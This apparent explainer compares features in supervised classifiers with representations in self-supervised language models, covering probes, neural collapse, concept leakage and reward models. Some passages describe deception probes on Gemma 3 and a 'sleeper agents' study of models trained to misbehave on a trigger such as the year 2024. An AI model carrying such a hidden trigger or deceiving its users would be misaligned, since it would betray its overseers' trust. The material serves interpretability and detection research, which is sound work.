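# How self-supervised language model representations differ from features in supervised classifiers

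## What are features, labels and probes?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a score, through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another. These intermediate lists are the network's internal representations, and what they encode depends a good deal on how engineers trained the network. In supervised training, people attach a label to every example ("spam", "cat", "dishonest") and an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. In self-supervised training, the correct outputs come from the data itself. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, begin with self-supervised training. They learn to predict the next piece of a text, and nobody labels the text as honest, sarcastic or sad.

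Researchers find patterns inside language models that track honesty, sentiment and many other things people have words for. They tend to describe these patterns in terms from supervised learning, so "an honesty feature" in a language model sounds like the "honest" output of a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories. The two have different origins, and explaining how they differ requires a few terms.

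### Activations and directions

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Language models compute a separate activation for each token (a word or part of a word). In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) puts the figure for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at more than 10,000 numbers per token.

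Two dimensions are enough to show how people read such a list. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and for some text it produces the activation h = (3, 1). A *direction* is another vector in the same space, say v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives their dot product:

v·h = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

This number measures how far the activation extends along v. A second text with activation (−2, −1) gives −2.0. A third has the longest activation of the three, (4, −3), but gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 because that activation is at a right angle to v. If v tracked honesty, a researcher would read the three texts as honest, dishonest and neither. But the arithmetic doesn't show whether v tracks honesty, which has to be established separately.

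A *feature* is a property of the input that a network's activations encode, for instance that a text is in French or contains a negation. It need not match anything a person would name. It also need not have its own neuron, since a layer may hold more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, uses the word more narrowly, for structures that correspond to a concept and that also affect the model's behaviour when someone changes them. The wider definition assumes neither condition, which is useful when those conditions are in dispute.

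### A classifier and a language model

Imagine that a company collects thousands of short statements and pays people to mark each one "honest" or "dishonest". Engineers then train a network on the marked statements. From the final layer's activation h, the network computes a single score called the *logit*, z = w·h + b, where the weights w are a direction and the bias b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts the logit to a number between 0 and 1, which is the network's probability that the statement is honest.

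Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the same calculation for a film review, using six hand-picked numbers in place of a neural network's activation. Two of these numbers are the counts of positive words (three) and negative words (two), which have weights of 2.5 and −5.0. With the remaining terms, the logit is 0.833, which the sigmoid converts to a 0.70 probability that the review is positive. A neural classifier ends with the same calculation, but training determines the numbers that go into the sum as well as the weights.

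Training usually measures error with *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the honesty classifier puts 0.70 on "honest" and the annotator agreed, the loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. If the annotator wrote "dishonest", the loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. The training algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The annotators' labels define the intended meaning of the finished network's output, which makes that output a *labelled feature*. The classifier may still get honesty wrong, but anyone can check its output against the labels.

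The language model in this comparison is trained without those labels. At each position in a text, it produces one logit for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to 1. In a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The text continues with "all", so the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.44, roughly 0.82. The same formula is used to train the classifier, but the language model's correct answers come from the order of words in the text.

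A large collection of text contains court testimony, advertisements, apologies and letters from swindlers, and keeping track of who is being honest would probably help a model predict what comes next. So the model may well encode honesty, but it has no output for honesty. Its vocabulary presumably includes the token "honest", but that token's logit reflects how likely the word is to come next, not whether the text so far is honest.

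Human judgement also enters the training of commercial chat assistants. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages that follow pretraining (the next-token stage). Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests with suitable responses. In preference alignment, someone, usually a person, marks one of two continuations as accepted and the other as rejected. The "accepted" label applies to a whole response, and it can reflect politeness, accuracy or length as easily as honesty. The comparison with supervised classifiers is therefore cleanest for a model at the end of pretraining.

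### Linear probes

To look for honesty inside the language model, a researcher can take the company's marked statements, run each one through the model, and record the activation h at some chosen layer. The researcher then fits a small classifier to these recordings:

p(honest) = σ(w·h + b)

This is a *linear probe*. It has the same formula as the last step of the honesty classifier, but training it changes only w and b. The network is frozen, so the honesty labels don't affect the activations h. In the classifier, the labels shape the whole network during training, including the layers that produce h. With the two-neuron layer from before, a probe with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1 would give the three texts probabilities of 0.83, 0.05 and 0.27.

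Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers, which can take measurements in many places without affecting what they measure. Their probes on image classifiers predicted the same categories that the networks were trained to predict. In ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they tested. They also pointed out that one could fit a probe to different labels, to test whether part of a network holds information about some other factor. Anyone who probes a pretrained language model for honesty needs such labels, because the model's training included none for honesty.

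*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes a real case much like the imaginary one. Researchers collected honest and deceptive responses from Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, recorded the activation at the last token of each response, and fitted a probe at every layer. In the smallest model, which has about a billion parameters, the best probe was at layer 8 of 26 and classified 98.3% of the responses correctly. Its AUROC was 0.999, meaning that if one picks a deceptive and an honest response at random, the probe gives the deceptive one the higher score about 999 times in 1,000. This shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

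### The linear representation hypothesis

A linear probe can only detect information that a dot product can extract from an activation, so it relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the conjecture that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. If the hypothesis holds, the dot product of an activation with that direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to an activation should shift the network's behaviour accordingly.

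Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every concept acts as a direction and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, from a weak version, in which only some concepts do. The weak version has a fair amount of support. In older word-vector models, the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives this as an example of a concept, gender, acting as a direction. There is also theoretical support from Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), who used a simplified mathematical model of text in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* to show that next-token training with softmax and cross-entropy, together with the built-in tendencies of the training algorithm, favours linear representations. They confirmed some of the theory's predictions on LLaMA-2, a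 language model from Meta.

The strong version looks wrong. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) cites the days of the week and the months of the year, which some networks arrange in a circle. One direction can't capture a circle because a dot product flattens it onto a line. If January and July sit at the two ends of that line, April and October land on the same spot in the middle. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but should not be taken as a general law.

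Yao and colleagues also object that the hypothesis is several hypotheses under one name. A probe's weights and the average difference between honest and dishonest activations are both lists of numbers of the same length, and people tend to treat them as interchangeable. Suppose both are (1, 1) in the two-neuron layer. If an engineer doubles the first neuron's output and adjusts the next layer to halve it again, the network computes the same thing as before. But the difference between honest and dishonest activations becomes (2, 1), and the probe's weights must become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. The two vectors matched only because of an arbitrary choice of scale. So a direction that is good for reading honesty from a model's activations isn't necessarily the right one to add to them.

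Even if the model has an honesty direction, the hypothesis doesn't help us find it among the countless other directions in the space, so someone has to supply a label.

### Where a human label can enter

Human labels can serve as the targets used to train a network, as the data used to train a probe afterwards, or as the names researchers give to something they have already found. Most of the confusion on this subject comes from failing to distinguish these three uses.

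The effect of a labeling mistake depends on how the label is used. Suppose the company's annotators misread their instructions and marked every statement as polite or rude instead of honest or dishonest. Training a classifier on those labels would produce a different network, a politeness detector with activations shaped for politeness at every layer. Fitting a probe to the same labels would produce a different w and b, but the language model's weights would not change. Whatever the model encoded about honesty would still be there, and a new probe with the right labels could look for it. A label can also be a name that a researcher gives to a direction found without labels, after reading the texts that score highest on it. One researcher might call the direction "honesty" and a colleague might call it "politeness", but the choice of name would not change the model or the direction.

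Researchers often name features after finding them. Chalmers discusses an Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet that split the model's activations into 34 million candidate features without using labels. One feature responded most strongly to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge. Naming the feature after the bridge seems justified, though other bridges could also activate it. The name "sycophancy", which the study gave to another feature, is less secure. That feature was active when the model was being sycophantic, but Chalmers notes that one can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy, so it is unclear whether the name describes something the model represents or only how it behaves.

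To label data for a probe, somebody has to know the right answers beforehand. Chalmers contrasts artificial settings, where this is easier, with realistic ones. If a network plays the board game Othello, a researcher can look at the board to see whether a given square has a black tile. It is much harder to establish which of a language model's statements were honest.

A study can also use one set of labels in its data and a different label to name the direction it finds. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. MacDiarmid's team paired a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", then subtracted the average activation for "no" from the average for "yes". They used the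 resulting direction to detect defection, and it picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%, although the examples used to compute it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The examples were labelled "yes" and "no", and the researchers' name for the direction, "defection", is based on the detector's test results. They suggested that many other directions would also have separated triggered from ordinary inputs, because the two lay so far apart in activation space.

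## What does a label fix in a supervised classifier, and what does it leave open?

A label fixes the meaning of one number in a classifier, namely the output that training compares with it. To see how, take the honesty classifier again, with its logit z and its probability p = σ(z). Write y = 1 for a statement that the annotators marked "honest" and y = 0 for one they marked "dishonest". The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is then a simple difference:

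dL/dz = p − y

Suppose p is 0.70. If the mark was "honest", the slope is −0.30, and the training algorithm pushes the logit up a little. If the mark was "dishonest", the slope is 0.70, and the algorithm pushes the logit down more than twice as hard. The annotators' marks are the only part of this calculation that has to do with honesty.

A classifier with more than two classes has one output unit per class, and the target is a *one-hot label*, a list with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. Before training, the units are interchangeable. One of them becomes the "cat" unit because the label has a 1 in that unit's position whenever the picture shows a cat.

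The labels also let people count mistakes. If the company keeps 1,000 marked statements out of training and the finished network disagrees with the marks on 70 of them, its error rate is 7%. The marks serve as *ground truth*, an independent record of the right answer, but they record what the annotators wrote, so the 7% measures how often the network disagrees with the annotators.

### Rated honest by these annotators

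Suppose the collection contains ten statements so alike that the network gives all of them the same probability p, and the annotators marked seven of them "honest". The average loss on the ten is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. A more confident output raises the loss, from 0.61 at p = 0.7 to 1.39 at p = 0.99. So an output of 0.7 estimates how often these annotators call such a statement honest, not how honest the statement is. The output would be the same whether seven statements were honest and three were lies, or all ten were honest and the annotators got three wrong.

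Scattered labeling mistakes mostly make the network less confident. Consistent ones are worse because they don't show up in the error rate. If the annotators treated hesitation as a sign of lying, the network would learn to do the same. Because the same people labeled the 1,000 test statements, its test score would improve as it learned their mistake.

A network can also predict the correct labels from another property that happens to accompany the labelled one. Researchers call such a property a *shortcut*. For example, if all the honest statements came from court transcripts and all the dishonest ones from advertisements, the network could tell them apart by legal vocabulary alone.

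A classifier can learn a shortcut to a label. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used a well-known set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as black-winged, they gave every crow that label. This removes many mistakes, but "black wings" now means that the bird belongs to a species whose members mostly have black wings, and a crow gets the label even when its wings are out of view. A network could therefore predict wing colour by recognising a crow from its beak.

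High accuracy would not rule this out because, as Koh and colleagues note, a network relying on spurious correlations can still score well if the test data contain the same correlations. There is also evidence that this reliance occurs. A 2021 study by Margeloiu and others, cited in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an output. It found that a unit could predict its concept accurately without relying only on the features specific to that concept.

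### Neural collapse

One-hot labels also have a strong effect on the layer just before the output. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when engineers go on training a classifier that already gets every training example right. The loss can still fall at this stage, since −ln p reaches zero only when p is exactly 1. Across three network designs and seven standard datasets, the researchers saw the last layer's activations settle into the same regular pattern, which they named *neural collapse*. With K classes, it has four parts:

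1. All training examples of a class come to share one activation, the class mean.
2. The class means, once one subtracts their overall average, have equal lengths, and every pair of them is at the same angle, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1). Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame.
3. The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The network's decision reduces to choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the activation.

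The cosine in part 2 follows from the symmetry. Subtracting the average makes the K vectors add up to zero, so the dot product of their sum with any one of them is also zero. If each vector has length 1, this dot product includes 1 from the chosen vector with itself and cos θ from each of the K − 1 others. So 1 + (K − 1) cos θ = 0, which gives cos θ = −1/(K − 1).

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three classes, cars, trucks and dogs, with mean activations at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two means is −0.5, or −1/(3 − 1), so the angle between them is 120 degrees. If the output weights are four times the means, a picture of a car with activation (1, 0) gets logits of 4, −2 and −2, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.995 for "car" and 0.0025 each for "truck" and "dog". A new picture with activation (0.2, 0.5) is at distances of 0.94, 0.79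 and 1.54 from the three means, so the network classifies it as a truck.

Full collapse erases two kinds of information from this layer. Within a class, a taxi and a racing car end up at the same point, as do front and side views of a car. Between classes, differences in similarity disappear. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that cars are then as far from trucks as from dogs. In the honesty classifier, with K = 2, the two means point in opposite directions (cosine −1). A white lie about a haircut and an investment fraud would have identical activations, because the annotators gave both the same label.

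The equal spacing comes from how people encode the labels. The one-hot labels for cars, trucks and dogs are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and any two are the same distance apart. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, analysed a simplified model with a squared-error loss, in which the last layer's activations can take any values. They proved that when classes are equally common, the examples of each class still collapse to one point, however the labels are encoded. The rest of the pattern can depend on the encoding. For instance, rotating the label vectors rotates the output weights but not the class means, so the two no longer line up. It is still an open question which encodings lead to equal spacing.

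### How far real classifiers collapse

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists the conditions under which researchers expect full neural collapse: the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions, the classes are equally common, similar inputs don't carry different labels, and training continues well past zero error. Language models meet none of these conditions, as the next section explains. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) proves the result in its title under suitable conditions, and its experiments suggest that deeper networks collapse more fully.

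Training may not reach the solution that a proof identifies as the best possible. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary cross-entropy training rarely reaches full collapse. One reason is that halving the output weights and doubling the activations leaves the logits unchanged but reduces the usual penalty on large weights. The algorithm can therefore keep lowering the loss by rescaling, without improving the angles. When the researchers forced activations and weights to have length 1 and adjusted the loss accordingly, their networks scored at least 95% on measures of collapse and classified images more accurately than networks trained with the standard loss.

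Even a network that seems to have collapsed can retain distinctions missing from its labels. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) took CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and merged the classes in pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label. They trained a network on the five merged labels. Its activations formed five clusters, as the theory predicts, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. They grouped the activations without using the original labels, fitted a linear classifier to the groups, and recovered the ten classes with more than 93% accuracy on new pictures, about the same as when this kind of network trains on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

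Similarities between labels seem to be more fragile. Zhao and colleagues built a small artificial language in which each input had a colour and a shape, and the target was one of eight labels such as "red circle". The one-hot targets were equally far apart, so "red circle" was no closer to "red square" than to "blue star". Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape still had similar activations. After 10,000 passes through the 800 examples, that structure had weakened in the largest model and the activations had moved towards equal spacing. This suggests that similarity in the inputs can organise a representation without help from the labels, and that prolonged training on one-hot labels can then erode that organisation.

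Collapse also occurs mainly in the training examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms it on training data but does not find it on CIFAR-10 test images. So although the labels determine which distinctions training rewards, the activations in a supervised classifier's last layer can still retain much of what the labels leave out.

### The layers that nobody labelled

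The loss compares labels only with outputs, so training adjusts the hidden layers solely for their effect on the output. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes neither the outputs nor the loss. The labels therefore can't determine which neuron in a cat classifier responds to whiskers, even if one does. Hidden neurons sometimes encode several unrelated things at once, and researchers have to investigate them after training to find out what they encode, as they do with a language model.

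Koh and colleagues trained a standard network to name a bird's species, then used linear probes to test it for the 112 attributes. The probes were wrong on 9.3% of the attribute labels, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for networks trained directly on those labels. The probes also did worse on knee X-rays, where the labels were radiologists' ratings of things like bone spurs, with a typical error of 0.68 compared with about 0.53. Training a network to name species doesn't guarantee that a probe can read off wing colour, even though birdwatchers use wing colour to identify species.

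Classifiers and language models therefore differ most at the output. A hidden direction has no predefined meaning in either a cat classifier or a language model, though the classifier's labels do influence what its hidden layer is useful for.

### Labelling an inner layer

If the trouble is that hidden layers lack labels, one remedy is to supply some. Koh and colleagues did this with *concept bottleneck models*. They took an ordinary network, resized one of its layers to have one neuron per concept, and trained each neuron to match people's labels for its concept. The rest of the network had to make its prediction from those neurons alone. In the version that trains everything together, the loss is

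L = L_task + λ (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_k)

where L_task measures the error on the final answer, L_1 to L_k measure the errors on the k concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

The bottleneck model was about as accurate as a standard network. On the X-rays, it graded arthritis slightly better, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441. On the birds, it got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for the standard network. The bottleneck model also lets a radiologist who sees that it has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur correct that one value, which changes the predicted severity. Such corrections improved accuracy substantially.

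These neurons, which look like labelled features in the middle of a network, carry more information than their labels, a problem researchers call *leakage*. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained one unit to detect fours and another to detect fives, using data with every four and five removed, so the correct label for both units was always "no". They then froze these units and trained a second network to predict from their two outputs alone whether the digit was odd or even. The second network reached 69% accuracy, although one would expect 50% because labels that never vary can't help with this task.

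It could do so because each unit outputs a probability. Two pictures that are clearly not fours may get probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001, because the probability depends on how far each picture is from the unit's boundary between fours and everything else. Those small differences carry information about the shape of the digit. Nobody had trained the units on odd and even numbers, so the leak was a by-product of learning the concepts.

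Rounding each output to 0 or 1 removes much of this information. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with deliberately uninformative concepts predicted the final answer well when the units gave probabilities, but their accuracy fell to about 50% when the units gave only yes or no. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless concepts, even when limited to yes or no, could together reveal more about the input than one might expect.

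Joint training can make leakage worse, because encoding other useful information in the labelled units improves the network's predictions. Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task that depended on three independent concepts, but supplied labels and units for only two. A network given the true values of those two concepts scored an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck model scored 0.999, and each of its two units helped to predict the missing concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its "young" unit.

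Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the loss, which requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept but does not penalise extra information. A unit with enough capacity could therefore encode the entire input and still satisfy its label. They propose adding a penalty that grows when the unit's value is hard to predict from the concept label alone. For example, a unit that stores the background as well as whether a bird has black wings would incur a larger penalty than one that stores only the wing colour.

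Measuring leakage requires a definition, and a common one uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount that knowing A tells one about B. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the unit's output and Y the final answer, there is leakage when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In the digit experiment, C never varied, so I(C; Y) was zero and any information the unit carried about odd and even was leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores for several designs, each from one training run. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 and a probabilistic variant scored 0.108. An energy-based design scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and bypasses its concepts. A low score can therefore mean either that the labelled units are clean or that the model barely uses them.

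Espinosa Zarlenga defends a benign form of leakage, arguing that lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If nobody labelled "scales", a model that has to identify reptiles from the labelled concepts alone will do badly unless some information about scales gets through. He reports that models with this leakage can still respond properly when a person corrects their concepts, provided that training includes cases where all the concepts are set to their true values. This is a good argument for tolerating leakage in a tool meant to give accurate answers. But he also concedes that a unit can match its label almost perfectly and still carry information about something else, which is what matters for interpretation.

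### Reward models

Values get labels too. In preference alignment, developers often use people's choices between two responses to train a separate network called a *reward model*. They typically take a language model and replace its final layer with a single output, r(x, y), which scores a response y to a prompt x. If y⁺ is the response that the annotator preferred and y⁻ the one the annotator rejected, the usual loss is

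L = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

This loss is the honesty classifier's cross-entropy with the difference between two scores in place of the logit. Suppose two responses to a question about taxes score 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to an annotator preferring the first. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator does and 1.31 if not. Developers can hold back some comparisons and count how often the preferred response scores higher, so the output has a ground truth in the same sense as any other labelled feature.

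The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves that difference unchanged, so a score of zero doesn't mark the boundary between good and bad. Adding a different amount for each prompt doesn't change the loss either. The comparisons therefore give no reason to think that a response about taxes with a score of 1.5 is better than a poem with a score of 0.5, because no annotator compared the two.

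The size of the gap between two scores also doesn't measure how much better one response is. If 70% of annotators prefer the first of two responses, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether every annotator finds the choice difficult or 70% strongly favour the first response and the other 30% strongly favour the second.

The label behind a reward model's output records which of two responses particular annotators preferred under particular instructions, not "goodness" or "helpfulness" in general. If the instructions were to pick the more honest response, the score would track what the annotators judged to be honest, including anything they mistook for honesty, such as a confident tone. Only this output has a label. The layers beneath it come mostly from a language model, and if they contain a direction for honesty, the annotators'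 choices don't identify it.

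## Is next-token prediction not also classification with labels?

Next-token prediction is formally classification with labels, since each token in the vocabulary is a class and the token that comes next in the text is the label. In *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) call the training of generative language models "essentially a classification problem", and the formulas support this description.

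Write x for the text so far and h(x) for the last layer's activation, a vector with d entries. The model multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row of weights w_c for each token c. The result is the list of logits, z = Wh(x), and the softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(c | x) = exp(w_c·h(x)) / Σ_k exp(w_k·h(x))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is again cross-entropy, −ln p(y | x), where y is the next token. As in the honesty classifier, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability minus the target. In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", the correct token "all" had a probability of 0.44, so its slope is −0.56. The slopes for "the", "your" and "that" are 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Training raises the logit for "all" and lowers the other three, just as it would raise the "cat" logit for a picture of a cat.

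So training fixes the meaning of the output for "all", and held-out text provides a ground truth for checking the model's predictions. A person arguably even supplied the label by choosing to write "all".

### Four conditions that language modelling breaks

Supervised classifiers tend towards neural collapse, in which all the examples of a class end up with the same last-layer activation. Language modelling meets none of the four conditions under which researchers expect full collapse. In next-token prediction, a class consists of every context that precedes a given token, so full collapse would give a witness's truthful answer and a swindler's letter identical last-layer activations whenever the next word in both was "the".

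First, next-token prediction has too many classes for their means to form the equal angles that collapse requires. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d + 1 class means at equal angles, so the two-neuron layer that held cars, trucks and dogs this way could not add a fourth class. Xu and colleagues report that BERT, an early language model from Google that predicts missing words, has 768 dimensions and 30,522 tokens.

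The classes are also very unequal in size. In TinyStories, a collection of children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a token has about 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. Theory predicts that unequal classes form a distorted arrangement, with spacing that depends on how common the labels are.

Next-token labels are also ambiguous, because different tokens can follow the same context. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma comes next in only three quarters of those. The same context always produces the same activation, which can't be at both the comma's class mean and another token's class mean. Ambiguity also keeps the loss above zero. If "there" came next in the remaining quarter, the best the model could do would be to give the comma a probability of 0.75 and "there" 0.25, for an average loss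 of 0.56.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, describe next-token prediction as classification with *soft labels*. They group all occurrences of the same context and use the frequencies of the tokens that follow as its target. If a comma follows 75% of the time and "there" follows 25% of the time, then at the lowest possible loss the comma's logit is higher by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. A token that never follows, such as "giraffe", has a target probability of zero, so training keeps lowering its logit relative to the other two indefinitely. They trained a small model on simplified stories with a vocabulary of 104 tokens until its loss was within roughly 0.0001 of the minimum. Contexts followed by the same set of tokens then had activations pointing in nearly the same direction, even when the frequencies of those tokens differed.

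However, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that a context of thousands of tokens almost never occurs twice, so most training positions effectively have one-hot labels. Soft labels are common only for the first few words of a text. In principle, a model could therefore memorise the continuation of every long context and reach a loss near zero. But the condition also covers nearly identical contexts, and treating those as unrelated does little to help a model predict new text.

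The remaining condition is long training. Developers rarely train a language model on the same data more than a few times, and they stop well before the loss reaches zero.

### The test on TinyStories

A language model might still move some way towards collapse. Wu and Papyan ran the first large test of this, with 230 models trained on TinyStories. The models had between 1 and 12 layers, widths (d) from 64 to 1,024, and up to 205 million parameters. The stories contain 29,233 different tokens, so even the widest models had more than 28 classes for every dimension. The researchers computed each token's class mean by averaging the last-layer activations at all the positions where that token came next.

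Several properties of collapse became stronger with scale. As the models grew, the spread within each class shrank relative to the distances between class means, and width had more effect than depth. The class means also became more equal in length and more evenly spread in all directions. The token whose mean was nearest to the activation matched the model's top prediction far more often than chance, and generally more often in larger models.

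Overlap between pairs of means fell on average, but it varied more from pair to pair in larger models, so the angles between the means did not become more equal. The overlap was probably concentrating in certain pairs.

Full collapse also requires each class mean to align with its token's output weights, and this did not happen. The cosine between the two rose with more passes through the data but showed no meaningful trend with width or depth, though it varied less from token to token in wider models.

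Wu and Papyan also trained 21 copies of one small model, varying only the order of the training data. Agreement with the nearest-mean rule accounted for about half of the variation in the copies' loss on new stories. Alignment between means and weights accounted for about a third, although it had not increased with model size. These correlations come from small models trained for a single pass through the data and may not hold for larger ones.

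### Unfinished collapse or stored context?

The finding that classes tighten with scale is open to dispute, because it depends on how one measures the spread. For two tokens a and b, Wu and Papyan used

(σ_a² + σ_b²) / (2‖μ_a − μ_b‖⁴)

where μ_a is the class mean for token a and σ_a² is the average squared distance of its activations from that mean. The usual measure divides by the squared distance between the means. Wu and Papyan raised it to the fourth power to give more weight to tokens that are hard to tell apart.

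The fourth power makes this measure depend on the size of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 leaves the usual measure unchanged but divides this one by 100. Wu and Papyan also found that class means get longer in wider models, so part of the apparent tightening may be due to larger activations.

Abrahao (2026) reports making this mistake in an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*. With the fourth power, classes seemed to tighten by a factor of 145 between the smallest and largest models of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, but the difference in width alone accounted for a factor of 64. With the usual measure, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. Abrahao did not remeasure Wu and Papyan's models, so nobody knows how much of their trend would remain with the usual measure.

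Abrahao then measured 14 pretrained models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using Wikipedia text and a layer just before the last. He divided the variance of the activations into three shares: differences between contexts that precede the same token, differences between tokens of the same broad category, and differences between categories. Full collapse would reduce the first share to zero. That share was 79–91% in 13 of the models and 69% in the other, which had an abnormal geometry. No family of models showed a consistent trend with size.

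According to Abrahao, this variance is information about the context that the model has stored, and more training would not remove it. Part of the argument is a proof about categories of two tokens, such as "he" and "she". Let q be the average probability of "he", I the information that the context gives about which of the two comes next, and R the greatest allowed distance between their output weights. The spread D of the activations must then satisfy

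D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

If the context gives no information, the right-hand side is zero. If q is 0.5, R is 2 and the context removes all uncertainty, then I is ln 2 and D must be at least 0.69. Abrahao tested a closely related bound on 286 pairs of tokens in real models. The bound held for every pair, but the typical variance was 21 times the minimum it allows.

This proof doesn't explain the largest share of the variance. A model with one activation for every "he" context and another for every "she" context could satisfy the inequality and still be fully collapsed. Abrahao also found that the variance within single tokens does not track I.

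A simpler reason to expect that variance is that the model's probabilities depend on the text only through h(x). Suppose two contexts both precede "the", but one could easily have continued with "a" and the other with "his". To predict well, the model must give them different probabilities and therefore different activations, even though they have the same label. This supports Abrahao's interpretation, though it doesn't predict how large the share should be.

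Models also show little sign of slowly approaching collapse during training. Abrahao examined checkpoints from the ordinary pretraining of Pythia models. The share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps and then fell to about 6%, much as category structure faded in the artificial languages of *Structure Before Collapse*. But in four of the six model sizes, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8.

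### The word "honest" and the honesty of a speaker

Next-token prediction is a form of classification even if the model's representations don't collapse. A language model has a labelled output for every token, so the objection is correct about tokens. It doesn't apply to concepts, because training provides no targets for them.

Suppose a swindler writes, "To be perfectly honest, your money is safe." After "perfectly", the target is "honest", so the slope for that token's logit is p − 1 and training raises the logit. Now suppose a witness truthfully states, "The car was red." After "was", the target is "red", so the slope for "honest" is p and training lowers its logit slightly. Both adjustments are correct, even though the swindler is lying and the witness is not, because the output predicts the next token. No output represents the speaker's honesty, so training does not directly adjust any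 output towards it.

Even the different meanings of a word don't have separate targets, so "bank" is the same output whether the text is about money or a river. Wu and Papyan looked at 15 tokens with several meanings, including "bank", "bat" and "ring", in their most thoroughly trained model. For 13 of them, the class mean was closer to the overall centre than the average token's class mean, as one would expect if the mean blends different kinds of context.

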